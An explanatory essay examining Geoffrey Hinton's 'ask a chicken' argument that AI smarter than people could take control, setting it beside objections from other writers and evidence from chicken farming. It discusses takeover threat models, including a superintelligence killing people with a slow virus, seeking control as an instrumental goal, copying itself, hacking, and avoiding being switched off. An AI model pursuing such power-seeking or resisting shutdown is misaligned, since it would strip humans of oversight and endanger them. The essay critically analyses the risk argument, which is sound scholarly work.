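# Geoffrey Hinton's "Ask a Chicken" Argument About AI Smarter Than People

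## What Hinton said and the argument it sums up

"Ask a chicken" is Geoffrey Hinton's advice to anyone who wonders what life will be like once machines are smarter than people. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who worked for about fifty years on neural networks, the networks of simulated brain cells that today's AI runs on, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. When he left Google in May 2023 after ten years there, he said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI (Time, 2023). Two years later, on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he gave a less dramatic account. He said he left mainly because of his age, since he was 75 and making more mistakes when he programmed, and that wanting to talk freely at a conference at MIT determined only the exact date (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

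Hinton uses *apex intelligence* to mean the most intelligent kind of being around, which until now has been humans. A *superintelligence* is an AI much smarter than people at almost everything. In a *takeover*, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes. A takeover wouldn't have to kill anyone, but Hinton tends to discuss loss of control and extinction together, and his best-known probability estimate is for extinction.

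### The remark and its wording

The earliest recorded use of the line seems to be in Hinton's profile in Time's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), in the print issue dated 9 October. "This stuff will get smarter than us and take over," he told the magazine, and anyone who wants to know "what that feels like" should ask a chicken. He made much the same point on American television that week, without the chicken comparison. Hogg (2023) reports in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* that Hinton told *60 Minutes* he expected humans to become the second most intelligent beings on the planet.

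Hinton had added the phrase "apex intelligence" to his chicken remark by the spring of 2025, when he talked to Guyon Espiner of RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (RNZ, 2025), published on 28 May, ends with the remark. Bartlett's episode, from which most people know it, came out on 16 June and includes nearly the same sentence.

The change of wording matters. In 2023 the chicken stood for how it feels when something smarter has already taken over, but in 2025 it stood for no longer being the apex intelligence, which on its face is only a loss of rank. A sceptic would dispute that losing rank means losing control, and a listener who hears only the 2025 sentence could easily miss this point of dispute.

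The 2023 version has a different fault, which is that it makes a flat prediction, while Hinton usually expresses less certainty. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he calls people who think a takeover inevitable "crazy", along with people who are sure that all will be fine. He doesn't mention a chicken in that interview. He rests the worry on the general observation that, on the whole, "more intelligent things are not controlled by less intelligent things", and the only good exception he can think of is a baby controlling its mother. He was still using the observation in 2026, as a question to the listener, in an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. His newest image is of aliens. "Now we're creating alien beings," he told the *Guardian* in October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*,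 and he used the phrase again in November with Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

### The passage in the podcast

The purpose of the remark is clearest in the podcast, where Hinton gives his reasons along with it. It comes about half an hour in, after he and Bartlett have discussed ways people could misuse AI. Bartlett asks whether the dangers might combine. Hinton agrees, and says a superintelligent AI might decide to get rid of people. The obvious method, he says, would be a virus that was very contagious, very lethal and very slow, so that everybody had it before anybody noticed. Bartlett suggests another method, a false warning that tricks America or Russia into a nuclear strike.

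Hinton says a superintelligence would have so many ways of getting rid of us that "It's not worth speculating about." He had also refused to pick a method for Espiner. He says people have to "prevent it ever wanting to", and research should focus on that, because it would be smarter than us and there would be no way to stop it if it wanted to get rid of us. He adds that people aren't used to thinking about things smarter than themselves, and that anyone who wants to know what life is like "when you're not the apex intelligence" should ask a chicken.

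Bartlett gives the example of his French bulldog, Pablo, who didn't know where Bartlett was going that morning, doesn't know what he does, and can't talk with him about it. Hinton replies, "Yeah. And the intelligence gap will be like that." Bartlett then asks whether, if he is Pablo, he needs to find a way to make his owner not wipe him out. Hinton agrees and moves on to mothers and babies.

Hinton agrees with two separate claims here. The first is that people will understand a superintelligence about as well as a bulldog understands a podcaster. The second is that Pablo's safety depends entirely on what Bartlett wants. A pampered dog lives far better than most chickens, yet Hinton doesn't object when Bartlett swaps one animal for the other. That suggests he wants the animals to illustrate dependence more than ill-treatment.

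The chicken line first appears in the episode's opening trailer, which is spliced together from clips. The transcript in Metacast's *Godfather of AI* (2025) includes this trailer. In it, Bartlett asks why Hinton left Google, and Hinton says he wanted to talk freely at a conference about how dangerous AI could be. He adds that he had realized machines would eventually outsmart people, a situation nobody has faced before, and then says the chicken line. In the full conversation, the question about Google comes some 45 minutes after that line. The trailer leaves out his points that AI would have many ways to get rid of people and that nobody could stop it, along with his call for research into what an AI wants. The line therefore sounds like a gloomy aside from a man explaining why he resigned, with no hint that he thinks anything can be done.

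### The argument in steps

With the reasons put back, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will become much smarter than people.
2. A much smarter party can do as it likes with a weaker one.
3. The weaker party's life then depends on what the smarter one wants.
4. So people's safety will depend on what the AI wants.

The chicken example is relevant only to steps 2 and 3. It isn't evidence about whether AI will overtake people, so step 1 needs separate support, and Hinton puts more effort into defending that step than any other part of the argument.

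Step 2 is the most important step in the argument, but Hinton defends it least. He told Bartlett, without arguing for it, that there would be no way to stop a superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the same issue the "gorilla problem". He asks whether humans can keep control of machines smarter than themselves, given what happened to gorillas.

Step 3 follows almost directly from step 2. If the stronger side can do as it likes, the outcome depends on what it wants. The weaker side can then only try to influence what the stronger side wants, and this is what Hinton wants researchers to work on. People have an advantage over chickens here because they are building the smarter party, while chickens had no say in the making of humans. But this advantage lasts only until the AI becomes much smarter than people, because step 2 implies that they can't force it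 to change after that.

The four steps explain where the danger would come from, but they don't imply that an AI *will* want to harm anyone. Someone who expected AI to be kind by default could accept all four without worrying. To turn them into a warning, Hinton needs a further claim about what AI is likely to want, and he has had one since at least 2023. "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control," he told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*. A subgoal like this, which is useful for almost any final aim, is usually called an *instrumental goal*; staying switched on is another. In a September 2026 interview, summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said more bluntly that an AI so much smarter than us would often take control simply because "that's the way to get stuff done".

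### Why Hinton expects AI to overtake people

For most of his career Hinton thought the brain was better than anything he and his colleagues were building, but he changed his mind early in 2023. At Google he had been studying whether large language models could run on analog hardware, which would use far less energy, and the work made him see the advantages of digital hardware. Around the same time, a Google system called PaLM explained why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding.

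His case starts from how a neural network learns. The network's simulated brain cells are joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or *weight*, which is how many "votes" one cell gives for whether the next should turn on. The network learns by changing these weights slightly, say from 2.4 votes to 2.5. Because the network is digital, engineers can run exactly the same weights on two machines, which gives them two copies of one mind. The copies can then read different parts of the internet. If both start with the same weights *w*, and reading changes the first copy's weights by *a* and the second's by *b*, then averaging their weights gives each copy *w* + (*a* + *b*)/2. Each copy now has some of what the other learned, without having read the same text. A thousand copies can do the same with a thousand different bodies of text.

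Copies of a network can share what they learn by averaging their weights only because a given weight does the same job in every copy. This doesn't work for brains. Hinton told Bartlett that a full list of the connection strengths in Bartlett's head would be useless to him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry perhaps 100 bits each, and Hinton thinks they are lucky to manage ten bits a second. Networks that average a trillion weights share trillions of bits a second. By those figures, networks share information around a hundred billion times faster than people. Digital minds can also survive the loss of their hardware, because if somebody has stored the weights, they can be run again on a new machine.

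This explains well how an AI can come to *know* more than any person. Hinton estimates that GPT-4 knows thousands of times more than one person does, with about a trillion connections compared with the brain's 100 trillion. He uses compression to explain how an AI could also be smarter. To fit that much knowledge into so few connections, a network has to find what different things have in common and store the shared part once. He gives the example of asking GPT-4, when it couldn't search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. One clever answer is weak evidence, but the argument about compression doesn't depend on it.

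Hinton acknowledged a possible flaw in this argument in June 2025, when he told Bartlett that training on human data might somehow limit an AI to being not much smarter than humans. By the following May he had an answer, which he gave at a conference in New York and which Lichtenberg (2026) recounted in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. A model can reason from things it believes to a new conclusion, find that the conclusion contradicts something else it believes, and use the inconsistency as a training signal. That takes no new human data. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, similarly went from imitating experts to beating them decisively once it generated its own games. The method looks strongest in mathematics, where a contradiction proves that something is wrong. Elsewhere a model could make its beliefs perfectly consistent and still be mistaken about the world,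 so the method's usefulness outside such closed systems seems less certain than Hinton makes it sound.

Lichtenberg also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected within days that researchers "are NOT creating beings" and are producing interactive fiction that predicts the language of actual beings. Marcus was replying to Hinton's talk of beings and did not mention chickens. His objection mostly doesn't apply to step 1, because a system could out-think people without having any inner life.

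In September 2026, Hinton joined Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. This would be another route to step 1. Stan (2026) covered the warning in *The window for action may close*.

### How soon, and how likely

Hinton acknowledges that his dates are guesses. In the Nobel interview he gave a 50% chance of AI becoming smarter than people within four to 19 years. He said he had simply subtracted a year from the five to 20 years he had been giving a year earlier. In June 2025 he gave Bartlett an estimate of "between 10 and 20 years" for superintelligence, but said it might come sooner or take 50. At the New York conference in May 2026 he said he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and thought something like an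 Einstein might come within 20 years.

Since then he has talked less about when superintelligence will arrive and more about how long people have to prepare. After a briefing for US senators in September 2026, he said that Congress might have one year left to act, Ma reports. In an interview on 6 October, he allowed one or two years for regulation and safety work, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). A week later the *Guardian* reported his estimate as "a couple of years to adapt". By mid-November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected. The three-year warning in the headline of Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) comes from the other speaker, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

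Hinton's estimate of the danger hasn't changed. He told Bartlett that he often says there is a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping people out, and added that this was "just gut". He arrives at it by placing himself between two views he finds extreme. Yann LeCun, once a postdoc in his lab, thinks people will always stay in control of what they build, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton leans towards the hopeful end because humans are still the ones making the machines and are "pretty ingenious". The show's makers advertised the episode with "a real 20% chance", leaving out the lower figure and the fact that the estimate was a gut feeling. In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported Hinton's estimate as the same 10 to 20%, now within 30 years, and it was unchanged in October.

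Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science". Huang has a point about where the estimate comes from, and Hinton had already conceded it. According to Constantin's report, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. This argument works for any chance that isn't tiny, so the estimate could be off by a good deal without undermining it. The comparison is awkward, though, because a passenger can wait for the next bus, while Hinton told Bartlett that people won't stop developing AI because "it's too good for too many things". By Huxiu's account, he was asking in October for companies to prove their most advanced systems safe before release, as drug makers must, which is closer to inspecting the bus than to staying off it.

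## Whether greater intelligence brings control

Hinton mostly asserts step 2, the claim that a much smarter party can do as it likes with a weaker one. Others made similar claims long before him, usually using a different animal as the example, and some of them claimed much less.

### Pigs, rats and gorillas

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can digital computers think?*, the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He compared the danger to that of being "superseded by the pig or the rat". He said people don't worry about pigs and rats because they have lived with them for so long and the animals haven't become much cleverer. He thought machines were a nearer threat, and that if they ever overtook people, it would almost certainly happen within a thousand years.

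Turing allowed that people might keep the machines in their place by cutting the power at strategic moments, but said that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". This is a mild claim about a loss of rank, much like Hinton's 2025 wording taken at face value. In another talk from about the same year, Turing went much further. He said that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He mentioned Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* in making this prediction, and scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

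The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison with gorillas. According to the Oxford Martin School's page for his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of gorillas now "depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and human fate would come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The comparison does not show whether the result would be good or bad. A year later Bostrom explained why Turing's power switch might not help, in remarks that Katja Grace and her co-authors quote in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off, he said, but humans are "an intelligent adversary" and can plan around threats, which a superintelligence could do even better.

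Stuart Russell's gorilla problem commits him to less. He poses it as a question, in *Human Compatible* (2019), and the answer could be yes.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument its other common name, the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He says people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI will eventually be better at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control", and if it doesn't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species". Intelligence is only one of his premises, and in his conclusion he adds that the AIs would have to be autonomous agents pursuing large, long-term goals that by default conflict with what people want.

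AI Impacts set out the strongest version of the claim in order to examine it. In that version, humans lose control over the future once something with better cognitive abilities appears, and the future loses most of its value. Hinton comes close to this view when he says there would be no way to stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of us, though he hopes people can prevent it from wanting to.

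### What the cases support

All these versions generalise from cases, so it helps to put some awkward cases next to the familiar ones.

| Pair | Smarter side | Side in control | Means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and gorillas | Humans | Humans | Weapons, law, power over the forest |
| Humans and chickens | Humans | Humans | Breeding, confinement, feeding |
| Chimpanzees and mice | Chimpanzees | Neither | None |
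| Parasites and their hosts | Often the host | In some cases, partly the parasite | Evolved effects on the host's body or behaviour |
| Employers and cleverer employees | Employees | Employers | Pay, contracts, ownership |

The smarter side controls the other in only two of the table's five rows, gorillas and chickens. Humans are the smarter side in both, so these aren't really separate tests of the rule, and adding cows and whales wouldn't provide new ones.

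The chimpanzee row comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that takes the risk seriously. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice as a species. He also notes that human control over other species has limits. Turing's rats are a fair example, since they still live in cities whose residents want them gone. AI Impacts makes the same objection with elephants and moths. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma*, which has no brain, can make an infected rat less afraid of cats, in whose guts the parasite breeds. Hinton's own exception, the baby who controls its mother, is like the parasites and the employers, a case where the less intelligent side gets its way.

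One could reply that intelligence matters a great deal, but only past a threshold. Chimpanzees are smarter than mice but no better at the things that would give them power over mice, such as making traps and poison. Humans have that power because they are better at those things. Ngo's wording already allows for this, since he refers to the tasks by which people exert control rather than to intelligence in general.

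I think this reply deals with the mice, but it leaves one species as the only example of anything crossing the threshold, and one example isn't enough to show what happens when something else goes far beyond it. Perhaps people would then be like chickens. Or perhaps crossing the threshold is what matters, and a species that can write laws, inspect machines and notice that it is being outplayed is in a different position from one that can't. In that case, the employer would be a better model than the chicken. An employer often can't follow what a brilliant engineer is doing, but still decides whether the engineer gets paid. However, the engineer is only somewhat smarter, needs the salary and can't make a thousand copies of himself, so the employer's position is also weak evidence about a very large gap.

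Klotz (2026) also questions the value of intelligence in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without general intelligence, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and humans already face extinction risks of their own making. This has some force as an argument about survival, but horseshoe crabs have survived without controlling anyone, so it doesn't show whether intelligence brings control. If a superintelligence took control from people and then destroyed itself within a century, its short life would be little comfort to them.

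### Brains or culture

A deeper objection is that people owe their power to what they learn from one another and pass on over generations, rather than to their individual brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued for this account of human success, and AI Impacts lists a version of it among its counterarguments. Carlsmith cites Henrich on the point that a single unaided, uneducated human would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

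Some figures in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) support the objection, although he offers them for another purpose. Around 5000 BC, humanity took about two centuries to increase production enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By the time he wrote, the world economy was growing by that amount every ninety minutes, more than a million times as fast. Human brains hardly changed in those seven thousand years, so better brains can't explain the difference.

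Differences in the brain may still explain why humans gained more power than other species. Bostrom says that fairly minor changes in the brain let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture far better than any other species. Chimpanzees had as much time but didn't build cities. On this reading, the brain made culture possible, and culture then gave humans most of their power.

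Carlsmith answers that AIs can also form groups and build technology. He adds that companies and countries, however capable, are limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that an organisation entirely of AIs wouldn't be. If Hinton is right about how quickly copies of a network can pool what they learn, AI's largest advantage over people would be in culture. AI can also build on existing human knowledge, since developers train it on much of what humans have written.

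That seems to me a good answer about knowledge. But accumulated culture also includes power stations, ports, bank accounts and the habit of obeying a judge, and an AI doesn't acquire these by reading about them. Carlsmith also leaves the question open, naming the role of groups and the role of culture, technology and trade as two important ways the warning about building smarter agents might mislead.

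### Chickens didn't build humans

Carlsmith thinks another difference matters more than the mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI and what they let it do. Chickens did nothing to steer human evolution either. Bostrom makes the same point in the description of his book, where he writes that humanity has one advantage, which is that "we get to make the first move".

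The objection shows that the animal comparison leaves out something important, but if step 2 is right, the advantage of building the AI ends once it is much smarter than its makers. Carlsmith says it is a substantial further question whether people will control the building process well enough. He finds the parallels between evolution and current training methods "somewhat sobering", since evolution shaped humans, who do many things it didn't select them to do. Similarly, parents have a large say in how a child turns out but little say in what their child does at forty.

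### Whether there is an apex

Hinton's phrase "apex intelligence" implies that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject that idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which responds to the literature on AI progress in general and doesn't discuss Hinton's chicken. For them, a mind is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. There is no non-arbitrary way to weigh all these goals and environments against each other, so for any formula that gives each mind a single score, somebody can devise another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

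They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to errors that few humans would make, even in fields where it is brilliant. They also point out that human abilities are narrow, since people can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Faulting an AI system for failing at tasks far from its own, they say, is as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for doing badly in the dolphin's environment.

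The objection depends on the AI being behind on some tasks. Suppose an AI scores *a*₁, *a*₂, … on a list of tasks, a person scores *b*₁, *b*₂, …, and each task has a positive weight *w*ᵢ for how much it counts. The overall scores are then Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ and Σ*w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. If the AI is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, the choice of weights can decide which overall score is higher. But if the AI is ahead on *every* task, its overall score is higher whatever the weights are. A superintelligence comes close to that by definition, so a person could score higher overall only if the few remaining tasks had enormous weight.

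Most tasks hardly matter to the question of control. Carlsmith avoids the problem of a single scale by asking whether AI outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. An AI that excelled at these could be dangerous even if it failed at things a child can do. Its gaps could also help people, because a system that makes odd mistakes is easier to catch out. "Apex" is therefore a poor word for what Hinton fears, and he could drop it without losing much of the argument. The comparison would be less neat, though, because a chicken isn't better than people at anything that would help it escape their control.

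### Intelligence and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters rather than intelligence. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In a sense they are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. On this view, a very capable AI is dangerous only if it also has power, and people can limit its power by auditing and monitoring AI systems and restricting their permissions.

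By November 2026 they conceded more about capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, they called AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly. They also took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They still held that how fast AI has effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability, and they called society's resilience the most neglected defence.

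The distinction is sound, and it explains the last row of the table, where the clever employee has the intelligence and the employer has the power. Hinton has to show that a large enough advantage in intelligence can be *converted* into power. The AI might take power by hacking or by manipulating people, or people might give it power because it is useful. An owner who lets an assistant run the accounts, answer the letters and order the stock has given up much control, even if the assistant never sought it. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy depends on people continuing to refuse permissions that would be profitable to grant, and Hinton's remark that AI is "too good for too many things" is a reason to doubt that they will.

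### Whether people would have time to step in

A related hope is that people would see trouble coming. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this from the popular press and rebuilt them as one argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints:

- building it at all
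- giving up control of the resources it runs on
- automating the whole economy
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- failing to switch it off once it became a threat

People have several opportunities to intervene, so they can prevent the disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as people need plants to produce oxygen, and so would want to preserve humanity. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

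Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless, because it would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on the financial markets, break into military networks, store copies of itself in many places, and make power grids and banks so dependent on it that switching it off would do serious damage.

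This reply is weaker than it looks. Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence as greater *cognitive* performance and conclude that such a system would probably get resources without human help, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether thinking better is enough to get resources. Some items on the list are easy to believe, especially copying and hacking. It is harder to believe that a system could do without the people who make the chips and keep the power stations running. Until machines can do that work, Richards and colleagues have a point about what a superintelligence would lose by killing everyone. It might still control people while needing them, as a farmer does with his animals.

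Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it relies on people recognising a dangerous system in advance and agreeing not to build it. New abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning, and researchers still understand little about how the models work inside. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, no leading lab took part.

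### How many people rely on the intelligence gap

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence of how much weight people in the debate give this question. The study was first released in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them about AI.

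The researchers used language models to break down what each guest said about AI's risks into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and its premises. Two models extracted the chains separately, and a third compared their results and produced the final version. The models also added premises that speakers had left unstated, and labelled every premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgment. Two doctoral students then checked 200 chains and accepted 196 of them without reservation.

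The study has 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic chains with pessimistic chains from other speakers and looked for the disagreements that led to the opposing conclusions. About 40% of these disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% facts and only 11% values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. This is much the same dispute as the one about checkpoints.

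The researchers also grouped the chains by the mechanism each relied on. In one group, which closely matches Hinton's claim, AI passes human intelligence and people can't control it because a vastly smarter entity can predict and exploit less intelligent beings. Only four speakers relied on this mechanism, in six chains. Three speakers, in three chains, argued the opposite, that intelligence and autonomy are separable and people can keep control of a very intelligent system. These are small numbers from a single podcast whose host picks the guests, and they measure how often people use an argument, not whether it is right. The most common pessimistic mechanism, with 12 speakers and 14 chains, was a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human welfare, so those speakers were worried about its goals as well as its intelligence.

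## What the lives of chickens show and whether it carries over to people

Chickens are a good example of step 3, the claim that the weaker party's life depends on what the smarter one wants. People want meat and eggs from them, and that decides almost everything about a farmed chicken's life, including its length.

### How farmed chickens live

About 22.7 billion chickens were alive at any one time in 2016, according to *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018). *The Number of Chickens in the World Means They Outnumber Humans* (Ólafsson, 2024) gives a ratio of 3.5 chickens to each person, which would be roughly 28 billion. People kill far more than that each year, because most chickens die so young. Sentient's *How Many Chickens Are Killed Every Year?* puts the number killed for meat at 75 billion a year. Another six billion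 are newly hatched males of laying breeds, which producers gas or shred because they will never lay eggs and don't make good meat. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) counts 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, most of them chickens, up almost 2% from the year before.

A meat chicken lives five to seven weeks. Its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, lives three to 11 years in captivity. But sparing a meat chicken from slaughter wouldn't help it much, because breeders have changed its body so much. At 56 days old, a typical bird of 1957 weighed just under a kilogram and one of 2005 weighed 4.2 kilograms, according to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*. Its bones, heart and lungs haven't kept up with its muscles, so many birds go lame. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which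 moving slaughter from five weeks to nine raised the death rate sevenfold. The parents of meat chickens have the same genes and must survive long enough to breed, so producers keep them hungry, in some cases feeding them only every other day.

Laying hens live for about a year. Some live in barns or have access to the outdoors, while a hen in a traditional battery cage typically has less floor space than the area of a sheet of typing paper. A commercial hen lays more than 320 eggs a year, compared with perhaps 10 to 15 for a wild junglefowl, according to *Comparison of keel bone traits, eggshell production, and physiological parameters* (Hildebrand, Neukirchen and colleagues, 2026).

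Farmers and breeders wanted cheap meat, and lameness in the chickens was an unintended result. This supports Hinton's argument because it shows that a smarter party can do great harm without ill will.

The history of the chicken also shows that the intelligence gap alone determines little about how chickens live. Bennett and colleagues measured 486 leg bones from 74 sites in London and found that until about 1340 the city's chickens were about the same size as junglefowl. The most dramatic changes came after 1950, when people had new breeding methods, heated sheds and a mass market but were no more intelligent than before. A chicken in medieval London had a rather different life from a chicken today. So the example supports step 3, but it gives little idea of what kind of life people would have.

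### Whether hens that lay well are well

The only published reply to the chicken remark seems to be a half-joking column by Monte Dwyer, an Australian author who grew up on a poultry farm. In *Happy as Larry. Either way, AI will feed the chooks*, Dwyer (2026) says that battery hens are mostly happy, mainly because only well-kept hens lay at the best rate, so farmers have an interest in looking after them. He adds that the hens "know no different". He acknowledges that farmers kill the hens when they stop laying, and kill males even earlier. He concludes that Hinton's comparison may not be so outrageous, because governments, lobbyists and the very rich are already taking away people's liberties.

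If Dwyer's main reason is right, being useful to a superintelligence might be tolerable. That reason can be tested, because researchers have studied what laying does to hens. Much of this work concerns the keel, the ridge of the breastbone that anchors the flight muscles. Hildebrand and colleagues report that keel fractures affect between 50% and 100% of laying hens and cause pain. Armstrong, Rufener and colleagues (2020), in *Keel bone fractures induce a depressive-like state in laying hens*, found that the injury also affects hens' mood.

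The best evidence on what causes keel fractures comes from an experiment by Eusemann, Patt and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Egg Production in the Etiology of Keel Bone Damage*. They took 200 hens from two related lines, one laying about 320 eggs a year and the other about 200, and gave some of the hens an implant that stopped them laying. They X-rayed every hen up to seven times between 12 and 62 weeks of age. Stopping a hen from laying cut her risk of a fracture by 80%, and hens of the high-laying line had a 66% higher risk than hens of the other line. In the last round of X-rays, 20 of the 26 untreated hens in the high-laying line had a broken keel.

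The likely reason is calcium. A laying hen needs two to three extra grams a day for eggshell, and 30 to 40% of the calcium in the shell comes from her skeleton. The implant also lowered the hens' oestrogen, which affects bone, so the researchers gave a smaller group both the implant and extra oestrogen. Those hens didn't lay either, and their risk was 94% lower, which suggests that laying itself is the cause. This isn't certain, because the hens that didn't lay also moved less by the end and may have bumped into things less often.

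Hildebrand and colleagues compared a commercial breed with two kinds of chicken not bred intensively for eggs. Five of the 12 commercial hens broke their keels, and none of the others did. The groups were small, but all the birds had large outdoor enclosures, so cramped housing can't explain the difference.

Some of the research favours Dwyer. According to *Behavioral Differences of Laying Hens with Fractured Keel Bones within Furnished Cages* (2016), fractures are typically least common in conventional cages, the kind of housing he is defending. Fractures also reduce laying, so a farmer may be able to use a drop in eggs to identify which hens in a flock are in trouble. But egg counts are a bad guide to how well the flock is doing overall, because breeders have produced hens that keep laying at a rate their bones can't support.

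The farmer's interest also differs from the hen's. A farmer earns money from the whole shed, so making each hen worse off can be profitable. Suppose 10,000 hens lay 320 eggs each, or 3.2 million in total. If the farmer adds 2,000 hens and the crowding cuts laying to 300 eggs each, the shed produces 3.6 million. Whether that is profitable depends on the price of feed and hens, but nothing in the calculation protects the individual bird. Singer, a philosopher, and Tse, a researcher who has worked for an animal charity, describe a real case in an article about AI in farming for the magazine *Noema*. Antibiotics kept farm animals healthier, and producers used them to pack in more animals. Singer and Tse expect the same from AI systems that monitor animals' health.

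A broken bone hurts a hen even if she has never known a better life. The idea that hens know no different would also be less of a comfort to people, because the first generation to live under a superintelligence would remember what came before, and later ones could read about it.

### Whether numbers count as success

Another defense of the chicken's position is that no bird has ever been so common, so coming under human control may have been the best thing that happened to the species. In *Sapiens* (2014), the historian Yuval Noah Harari granted that farm animals are a success by the number of copies of their DNA, but he argued that this measure leaves out how the animals feel, and that domesticated chickens and cattle are among the most miserable creatures that have ever lived.

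If *N* chickens have an average welfare of *w*, their total welfare is *N* × *w*. More chickens therefore make the total better if *w* is positive and worse if it is negative. So the size of the population can't show that chickens are doing well, because anyone who uses it that way has already assumed that their lives are worth living. Dwyer at least argues for that assumption.

The chicken population is also less secure than its size suggests. Each year, 75 billion chickens die, and people replace the whole population nearly three times over. If people stopped wanting chicken meat, most of the population would be gone within a couple of months. Meat chickens can't survive without human care, and three companies supply 90% of the chicks.

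Harari also gave nearly the same advice before Hinton did. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he suggested that anyone wondering how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people should look at how people treat less intelligent animals. He called the analogy imperfect but the best available, since people can observe it rather than imagine it. Harari meant this partly as a criticism of farming. Hinton's remark can also serve as one, because it frightens only listeners who already suspect that a chicken's life is bad, and they might then ask why they pay for it.

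Animal advocates don't seem to have taken up Hinton's remark in print, though some have written about AI and farming without mentioning it. Singer and Tse want AI companies to refuse work for factory farms. In *What Could AI Mean for Animals?*, Bollard (2023) guesses that if AI systems ever become able to feel, people will treat the human-like ones well and the animal-like ones badly, which would put AI rather than people in the chicken's place.

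### Whether a superintelligence would have any use for people

Chickens live as they do because people want something from them. People hunted some gorillas for meat, but mostly they wanted the forest, which they cleared for farms, timber and mines, and gorillas are now endangered. By choosing chickens, Hinton describes a species that people want to keep and breed in large numbers, which is an odd example to give straight after describing a virus that kills everybody.

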